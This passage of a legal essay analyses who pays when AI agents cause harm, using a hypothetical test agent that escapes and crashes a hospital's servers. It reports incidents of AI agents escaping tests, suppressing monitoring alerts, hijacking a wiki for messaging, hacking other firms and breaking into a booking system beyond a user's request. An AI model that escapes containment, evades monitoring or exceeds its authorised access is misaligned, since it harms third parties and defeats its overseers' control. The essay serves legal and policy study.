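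A legislature could require each AI person to have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it causes, but it could equally require the firm to insure itself, without creating a new legal person. Gervais and Nay similarly conclude that attributing an AI system's acts to the humans behind it achieves the practical results that supporters want from personhood.

Shruti Rajagopalan adds a historical objection to legal personhood for AI agents in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Over two thousand years, the law has treated companies, religious endowments, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but always through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may act with no such person in charge. If the law appointed a human officeholder for each agent, that person or the firm behind them would serve most of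 the purposes of personhood.

Personhood has more appeal for an agent that nobody appears to be running, such as a copy that pays for its own servers from a cryptocurrency account. A victim would want to reach the money in that account. Maritime law allows something similar without treating property as a person in every respect. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage from a collision, even if the owner never appears.

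## Proving that the firm was at fault

If a court treats the agent as the firm's tool, the hospital still has to prove that the firm used it carelessly. The hospital must establish every element of negligence, from a duty of care to a loss that the law compensates. The injured patient would have to do the same in a separate claim.

### Duty to a stranger

The hospital had never dealt with the firm, but negligence law doesn't require a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that in the United States, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

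Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example close to the hospital case. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes serious property damage. They think it plausible that existing law would make the company liable, although they found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models.

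### What counts as reasonable care

A court would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done before and during the test. If the firm broke a statute meant to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred, an American court will often treat that as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the act is aimed at catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, so a hospital with one injured patient would struggle to show that legislators meant it to cover such a case.

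The firm's framework can itself be evidence. If the firm had promised to run dangerous tests only on isolated machines, the hospital could use that promise to show that the firm considered this precaution necessary. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, similarly alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". American courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care rather than as the legal standard. Otherwise, firms that promised less would be held to a lower standard.

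Ignoring the industry's usual safety practices also counts heavily against a defendant, but following them is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecasts on the radio. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the appeals court held the owners of these two tugs liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. An AI firm therefore could not win merely by showing that its rivals also left their test machines connected to the internet. Complying with government regulations usually isn't enough either, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

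The hospital would also need a computer security expert to apply these standards to the test. She might explain that a careful firm would have disconnected the machine from the wider network, checked for open connections before starting and set an alarm for outgoing traffic. If those steps would have taken an engineer one afternoon and the firm skipped all of them, the hospital should be able to prove breach.

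### Linking the breach to the crash

The hospital has to show that a particular failure caused its loss. This is easy if the failure was the open connection, since the agent could not have reached the hospital without it.

Causation is harder to prove if the firm's only failure was that nobody watched the test. Suppose the agent needed 40 minutes to get from the open connection to the hospital's servers and crash them. If an alarm would have brought an engineer to the controls within 15 minutes, the lack of an alarm caused the crash. If the engineer on call lived two hours away and nobody else could stop the test, an alarm would have made no difference. The firm would still have been careless not to have one, but the hospital could not recover damages on that ground.

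Hugging Face would face the same problem if it relied on the unauthorised message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. It would have to show that managers who knew about the board would have kept the tests closed in July, or reopened them with controls that worked.

Some victims never get as far as trying to prove fault. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

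### Why the exact path does not matter

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

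*The Wagon Mound* (1961) had the opposite outcome. A ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. On the evidence, the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could foresee that it would foul the wharf, but that was a different kind of damage, so they did not have to pay for the fire damage.

The hospital would rely on *Hughes*. A firm that tests an agent's code-breaking can foresee that the agent might get into somebody else's computers and damage them. It does not need to foresee that the computers would belong to a hospital, or that the agent would use them to solve puzzles.

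Whether the harm was foreseeable depends a good deal on how broadly the court describes it. The firm would describe it narrowly, as an injury from late treatment after a test program took over a hospital's servers. The patient would describe it broadly, as an injury from the failure of a computer system that people's health depends on, and would add that criminal attacks on hospitals had made that danger well known. The patient's description seems better, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept". Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

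Earlier incidents make it much harder for a firm to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, no developer could easily say that it had never imagined a test agent attacking an outside party. A developer's own warnings have a similar effect. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before July could count as warnings of the July attack.

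Warnings also have to concern the kind of harm that occurred. In a separate lawsuit, four nonprofit groups quote an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*). That estimate would be too general to help the hospital much. An internal report that the agent had tried to leave its test environment in two runs out of 100 would be far more useful.

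### Purely financial loss

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money. A claimant can usually recover financial losses that follow from an injury or from damage to her own property. If she has lost only money, she usually cannot recover it.

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows which losses courts compensate. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory lost £368 from damage to the metal in its furnace and £400 of profit on that metal. It also lost £1,767 of profit on four more melts it could not do without power. The court awarded the first two sums but not the third, because that loss did not come from damage to the factory's property.

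Judges worry that without such a limit one careless act could lead to endless claims. In 2019 California's supreme court applied the rule to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes.

The rule makes a large difference in the hospital case. The table compares the original crash with a version in which the agent only copies files and the hospital shuts down some systems to check them. It also includes an outside laboratory that loses $50,000 in fees while the hospital sends it no samples.

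| Loss | Agent crashes the servers | Agent only copies files |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, $1,600,000 | Recoverable | No injury |
| Rebuilding servers, $300,000 | Recoverable if corrupted systems count as damaged property | Probably not recoverable |
| Investigators, $200,000 | Probably recoverable, on the same condition | Probably not recoverable |
| Postponed operations, $900,000 | Probably recoverable, on the same condition | Probably not recoverable |
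| Laboratory's fees, $50,000 | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

The firm is equally careless in both versions, but it may owe $3 million in one and nothing in the other.

This is a serious obstacle for victims of data breaches. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's main costs were probably from investigating and rebuilding machines, and OpenAI could argue that these losses were purely financial.

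A claimant with a contract may be able to avoid the rule. After a data breach exposed users' names and email addresses, a Californian sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel, alleging that they had broken an implied contract as well as their common-law duties (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025)). Hugging Face might try a similar argument, since OpenAI was its customer, but the hospital does not have that option.

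### When a deployer removes a safeguard

In the hospital case, one firm trained and ran the agent. Often the developer, the deployer and the user are different parties, and each must take the care its role requires.

Suppose a developer sells an agent with a safeguard that stops it from entering any computer system without permission. A travel company switches the safeguard off because it slows down bookings. A customer then asks for a room in a full hotel. The agent breaks into the hotel's booking system, cancels another guest's reservation and corrupts the database, which costs $100,000 to repair. (Something similar may already have happened. Axios reports that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.)

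The travel company was plainly careless. The developer would argue that the company's decision to turn off the safeguard, not the agent's design, caused the damage. American courts now tend to accept this defence only if the other party's misuse was unforeseeable, and a developer that lets customers turn off a safeguard can foresee that they will do so. The court would then ask whether the developer tested the agent with the safeguard off and told customers what it found.

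These invented figures show how a court might divide the loss.

| Facts | Travel company | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manual clearly explained the danger | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Tests had revealed break-ins, but the manual's warning was vague | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| The manual was clear, but the customer told the agent to break the law if necessary | $70,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

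The division matters more if a defendant can't pay. Suppose the travel company in the second row has only $10,000. Some legal systems let the hotel collect the remaining $90,000 from the developer. In others, each defendant owes only its own share, so the hotel gets $50,000 in all.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main rule for firms that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. He calls these models "polymathic and protean" because one model can work in many fields and act as a speaker, a tool or an agent. He argues that a general, flexible rule suits them better than rules designed for particular products or activities. Product liability, for example,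 might not cover a model that a firm uses only internally, like the one in the hospital case.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence accounts better for benefits to people other than the firm. If a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, millions of people may be safer, but the firm earns little from their safety. Making the firm pay for every accident could lead it to give up useful tests.

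He would change negligence law in two ways. Under the first, which concerns the duty of care, courts would compensate economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Breaking into a hospital's computer systems would qualify, so the hospital might recover the cost of its investigators even if the agent had only copied files.

The second is a malfunction rule, borrowed from product liability. A jury could consider the case without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect. This would help the hospital because a break-in resembles the crime of hacking, but the firm could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

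Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington quoted in Axios, doubts that judges who regard AI as useful to society would hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo's prediction is in line with Ramakrishnan's recommendation. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, for which a defendant is liable even without fault.

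### What negligence leaves out

Victims can't see what happened inside the laboratory. The hospital could demand documents once it had sued, but California's experience suggests that this may be slow. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that the company responded to his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state government got no more than that, a hospital abroad could expect a long dispute over documents.

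Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court could find fault without examining the car's data. Carelessness is harder to infer from an agent's break-in. Drivers have obeyed traffic lights for a century, but nobody has established how often a careful laboratory's agents escape. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help most here, because it would let the hospital reach a jury before anyone knows how often that happens.

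Without established practice, it is also hard to say what care requires. Two experts could disagree about whether a firm should check its network once before a test or monitor it throughout. Courts will clarify this only slowly, because lawsuits take years and most settle before judgment. Calo replies that negligence law has already encouraged better testing and controls in computer security, where practices also had to develop. That is a good reason to expect improvement, but it does not help the victims of the first accidents much.

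Some victims would go uncompensated even with perfect evidence and a settled standard of care. Suppose reasonable care would reduce State A's five escapes a year to one. The victims of that remaining escape, who might lose $3 million, would have no claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would not help them if the firm could prove it had taken reasonable care. For the hospital, this is the most important objection, because no improvement in negligence law would remove it.

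Ramakrishnan himself also stresses that any form of tort liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and reporting them, because every warning a firm writes down may become evidence that it could foresee the harm. In the California case, Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A lawyer at another laboratory might respond by advising researchers to publish less. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation under which a government body or neutral experts would check that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

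### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its safety practices.

His first legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Xinhua lists what the state wants:

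- orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public;
- a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained;
- the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every customer reached by a false statement about safety, the total could be enormous. The orders probably matter more, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

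Bonta sues on behalf of the public and does not ask the court to compensate Hugging Face for its losses. He therefore does not have to prove the victim's losses or get past the rule on purely financial loss, which are two of the hardest parts of a negligence claim. Much of his complaint still reads like an argument about negligence, because he alleges that the defendant ignored warnings, monitored poorly and could have foreseen the harm. If he wins on those facts, later claimants may benefit, because American courts sometimes prevent a defendant from reopening an issue it has already lost.

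OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other laboratories is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

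### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The groups are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They want the companies to stop developing their most advanced models (ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)).

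The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely only on the Unfair Competition Law and ask only for a court order. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that their complaint names five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. The nonprofits cite the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents as evidence that the companies cannot control their systems.

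The statute does not allow private claimants to recover damages, and it requires them to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The loss requirement could be a problem for groups that no agent has attacked, although California's supreme court held in 2023 that an association could rely on staff time it had spent countering a company's practice. Even a judge who accepted all the evidence about past incidents might prefer an order to isolate tests over an order to stop developing advanced models, which would go much further.

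### Where the cases stand

Both lawsuits were still at an early stage in late November 2026, with no reported ruling in either. On 22 November Bonta repeated his unproven accusation that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

OpenAI does face ordinary claims, mostly about ChatGPT's conversations with its users. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which people allege that the chatbot caused psychological harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In June Florida filed its own suit, with two of the ten counts for negligence (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). These cases may clarify how much care a developer owes to people who use its product.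 The hospital never used the firm's product, so it would still have to persuade a court that the same duty extends to a stranger.

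## Holding the firm liable without proof of fault

Even with reasonable care, State A would still have one escape a year, and the victims could recover nothing in negligence. Strict liability would help them, but what they must prove depends on the kind. Under product liability, the injured patient must show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Under the rules on dangerous activities, the patient need only show that the firm carried on the activity and that this caused the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous.

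### The European Union's new rules on products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

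A product is defective under Article 7 if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the firm presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product through updates, the court can also consider defects that appear after the sale.

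The directive helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits of necessity and proportion. Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect if

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

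A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If a firm answered a patient's request for evidence with a few redacted messages, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did with his subpoenas, the court could presume that the agent was defective.

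Only human beings can claim, so the hospital cannot. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Of the $3 million loss, at most the patient's $1.6 million would qualify, and the part for suffering would depend on national law.

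A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, that the defect probably arose later and outside its control, or that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. It also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude that defence in some circumstances.

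The firm in the hospital case would first raise the market defence, because it was testing a model it had not sold. The patient could reply that "putting into service" includes a firm's own first use of a product. But that use must take place in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a court might not count an internal test as such a use.

The patient might have a stronger claim against the vendor of the software that was supposed to isolate the test, if a flaw in it let the agent out, because the vendor did sell its product. The vendor would argue that nobody knew about the flaw, but the defence depends on whether anybody could have discovered it, and the AI agent did so in a single test.

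UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) calls rules of this kind "qualified strict liability", because a court applying the defect test considers some of the same questions as in a negligence case. The directive does not help the hospital's negligence claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims, which would have made it easier for both businesses and individuals to obtain evidence and to connect a defendant's fault with what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, when no agreement was expected.

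### Whether an agent that disobeys is defective

Most people would call an agent defective if its operator told it to take a test and it escaped the test and broke into a hospital's computers. The firm could answer that this copy was identical to every other copy. If the agent escapes in one test out of 1,000, it is hard to say that only the copy in that test was defective.

American law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If the design itself is dangerous, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to proving negligence.

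The patient would prefer to call the escape a manufacturing defect, since the firm never intended it. The firm seems to have the better argument that it was a design defect, because the flaw lies in the training that all the copies share. The patient would then need an expert to describe a safer model that the firm could have built. That might be impossible if no laboratory knew how to train a capable agent that never exceeds its instructions.

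The European test does not depend on this distinction, so the patient could argue that the break-in was itself an obvious malfunction. The firm's best reply is that it had turned off the safeguards for a test, and that the public expects a system in that state to be contained, not to be harmless. On that view, the test environment failed, and the firm had built that for its own use and never sold it.

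The argument is much weaker for an agent a firm has sold with its safeguards on. Someone who asks such an agent for a hotel room is surely entitled to expect it not to hack the hotel and cancel another guest's booking.

American courts have begun to accept that AI can be a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead. It adds that a chatbot may become harmful after launch, which makes it hard to identify a fixed design.

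The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would settle by statute that the most capable AI models are products. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time, how well the developer had tested it, and whether security was reasonable. A developer would have to keep its records for six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. This would help victims, but most of the factors for judging defects concern how carefully the developer behaved, so a perfectly careful developer might still win.

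### Rylands v. Fletcher

Under an old rule of English law, a claimant can win without proving a defect. In about 1860 a mill owner named Rylands had a reservoir dug near a mine belonging to Fletcher. The workmen found five blocked mineshafts in the reservoir's bed, but nobody realised that they led to Fletcher's workings. Water broke through and flooded the mine, and in 1868 the House of Lords still held Rylands liable. Lord Blackburn had stated the rule that a person who keeps on his land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is liable for the natural consequences if it does.

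An agent that leaves a test through a flaw no expert knew about seems rather like the water in those shafts. UK Human Rights Blog makes this comparison for the Hugging Face attack, and suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident.

Later judges narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), the House of Lords required the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not how it came about. In *Transco* (2003), it limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land that create an exceptionally high risk, and treated it as part of the law of nuisance, which protects interests in land. The judges also thought the rule does not cover personal injury. The patient would therefore have no claim under it, and the hospital would have to argue that crashed servers count as harm to its land.

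UK Human Rights Blog doubts that English judges will create a broader strict liability rule for AI, because victims can sue in negligence over most of the reported incidents. It suggests that trespass to goods, the tort of directly interfering with someone's belongings, may fill some of the gaps. In 2026 the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware, but no English court has yet applied the tort to a break-in that nobody intended.

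### The American test for dangerous activities

In the United States, the same idea grew into strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for courts to weigh together. These factors support different conclusions for training, testing and release.

| Factor | Training a model | Testing an agent with safeguards off | Releasing a model |
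|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Low, unless the model practises on live systems | Disputed: one escape in 1,000 tests, but five a year | Low for most uses |
| Harm likely to be great | Not from training alone | Yes, if the agent is good at hacking | Possible in the worst cases |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Usually it can | Partly: isolation works until an agent finds an unknown flaw | Largely true, since the developer cannot watch every user |
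| Not a common activity | Few firms do it | Few firms do it | AI models are in everyday use |
| Unsuitable place | Rarely relevant | Relevant if the test machine can reach the internet | Rarely relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Probably not | Doubtful, since tests also reveal dangers | Probably not |

Testing seems to be the best candidate for liability without proof of fault. Release is the weakest, because courts do not normally apply the rule to everyday activities such as driving, even though driving kills many people. The American Law Institute's later *Restatement (Third)* keeps only the requirements that the activity be uncommon and that it carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care.

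The factor about reasonable care often decides the case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped it, because proper care could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. The firm in the hospital case would likewise argue that negligence law is adequate, because proper care would have meant closing its internet connection, which would have prevented the escape. The hospital would reply that a court should classify the activity as a whole, and that some agents will escape from tests even when there is no open connection.

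In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous. He cites developers' own reports that their models are getting better at hacking and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Some danger to other people's computers therefore remains after every precaution, as it does with blasting or nuclear waste. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working through cutting-edge research to decide what a careful laboratory would have done. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full harm.

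His point about juries is good, given how little established practice there is. But some remaining risk cannot be enough, since nearly everything people do carries some. A court would want to know how large the remaining risk is, and five escapes in 5,000 tests might or might not persuade it.

Porcaro concedes that the argument may fail, because courts built the doctrine around injuries and property damage, not financial loss and stolen data. He thinks they might apply it more broadly, especially where a cyber attack leads to physical harm. On that basis, the injured patient would have a good claim but Hugging Face a poor one, since Porcaro described the data known to be compromised by late July as fairly benign. Courts seldom extend the doctrine to new activities, so his other suggestion, that state legislatures should act, looks more promising.

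### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a second model bill, which does not require a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. It is aimed at general-purpose models from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. Strict liability would apply only if a model caused

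- the deaths of 100 or more people,
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people,
- more than $1 billion of property damage, or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The first three can build up over twelve months. If a developer's models injure 300 people by June and another 200 by December, the first 300 cannot know in June whether they will have to prove fault.

Every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be liable for the whole loss. If one firm trained a model and a smaller firm improved its hacking ability, the first firm would have to cover whatever the second could not pay.

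The bill would exempt deployers, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users unless a frontier developer controls them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the model. The bill would void such contracts.

The exemption is rather broad. A deployer that recklessly removed a safeguard would owe nothing under the bill, although victims could still sue it for negligence. The institute's product liability bill handles this better because it makes deployers jointly liable if they helped cause the harm.

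Neither model bill would let a developer defend itself by showing that the AI model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Both bills are stricter on this point than California's AB 316, which lets a defendant argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall well below the thresholds. It killed nobody, and there are no reports of injuries. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists other harm that OpenAI has since admitted. For example, its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a message board and leaked images of 53 ChatGPT users. All of this together caused far less than $1 billion of property damage.

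Hugging Face's lawyers would have to rely on the critical infrastructure threshold, the only one not defined by a number. The bill uses a federal definition that covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health, and adds assets that are similarly important to a single state. Many AI developers use Hugging Face, but nothing suggests that the intrusion shut it down.

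The hospital case would probably fail too, because few states would find a two-day outage at one ordinary hospital debilitating, though a state might depend heavily on its only trauma centre. Even if a court counted the entire $3 million as property damage, a developer's models would have to cause 334 such accidents in a year to cross the damage threshold.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration says it would rather rely on liability than on new safety rules. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary told a House committee that making AI's creators liable for what they build was the "best way to guarantee safety". Legal experts are less sure that current law can do this. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays when an agent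 goes rogue or how careful a developer has to be.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, she described the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harm their agents cause. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the bill aims to make it easier for injured people to sue developers for damages.

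The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is mainly a regulatory bill. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. Maloy wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a powerful system is widely used.

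Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would not pay for rebuilding the hospital's servers. The CLAIM Act is meant to help people recover their losses after an accident, while the SAFE AI Act is meant mainly to prevent accidents. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on its text in November 2026.

Another approach is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who support both kinds of liability say it would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

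Hawley also sponsors the AI LEAD Act with the Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. In the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin says that letting victims sue will force companies to design with safety in mind. He was thinking mostly of children and chatbots, but the bill defines AI systems broadly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, so victims of the 2026 incidents might be able to use it. Foreign developers would also have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier for an American hospital to sue them.

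Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, is closer to negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) reports that the bill would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. A claimant would presumably still have to show that the developer breached that duty.

### Proposals to limit liability

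Unlike the Future of Life Institute, some legislators want to give developers more protection. Illinois bill SB 3444 would do so for disasters of almost the same size as those the institute addresses. According to the blog post *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, if a frontier model helps to kill or seriously injure 100 people, or to cause $1 billion of property damage, the developer can avoid liability as long as it did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety reports. The post cites a WIRED report that OpenAI backed the bill.

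The table compares the two bills with ordinary negligence, assuming that the developer published its reports and was not reckless, and that the victims can prove carelessness where there was any.

| Law that applies | 50 deaths, careless developer | 150 deaths, careless developer | 150 deaths, careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence alone | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Liable in negligence | Liable | Liable |
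| Illinois SB 3444 | Liable in negligence | Not liable | Not liable |

The case for the Illinois bill is that developers would disclose more in return for protection from liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, their reports would explain, for instance, how they decide that a model has become critically risky and whether outsiders assess that risk. But the bill would leave a careless developer better off after causing 150 deaths than after causing 50, which is very hard to defend.

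In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a narrower shield from liability called the RISE Act. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. In return, developers would have to disclose information about training data and model specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Lummis argued that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. NBC News reported that the bill would not protect a reckless developer. The bill would not help the firm in the hospital case, because no doctor there was using the agent.

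Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes instead to shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This is reasonable for somebody who asks an agent to book a holiday, but less reasonable for a bank that gives an agent access to its customers' accounts.

### Useful work, open models and misuse

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would make useful work too expensive. Ramakrishnan fears this would happen to tests that reveal flaws in widely used software.

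State A's escapes would cost firms $15 million a year, or $3,000 a test. Firms would hardly give up important tests to save $3,000, but they might drop some that are worth less than that to them and more than that to everyone else. A government could pay for those tests. The estimate leaves out rare disasters, which could raise the cost a great deal.

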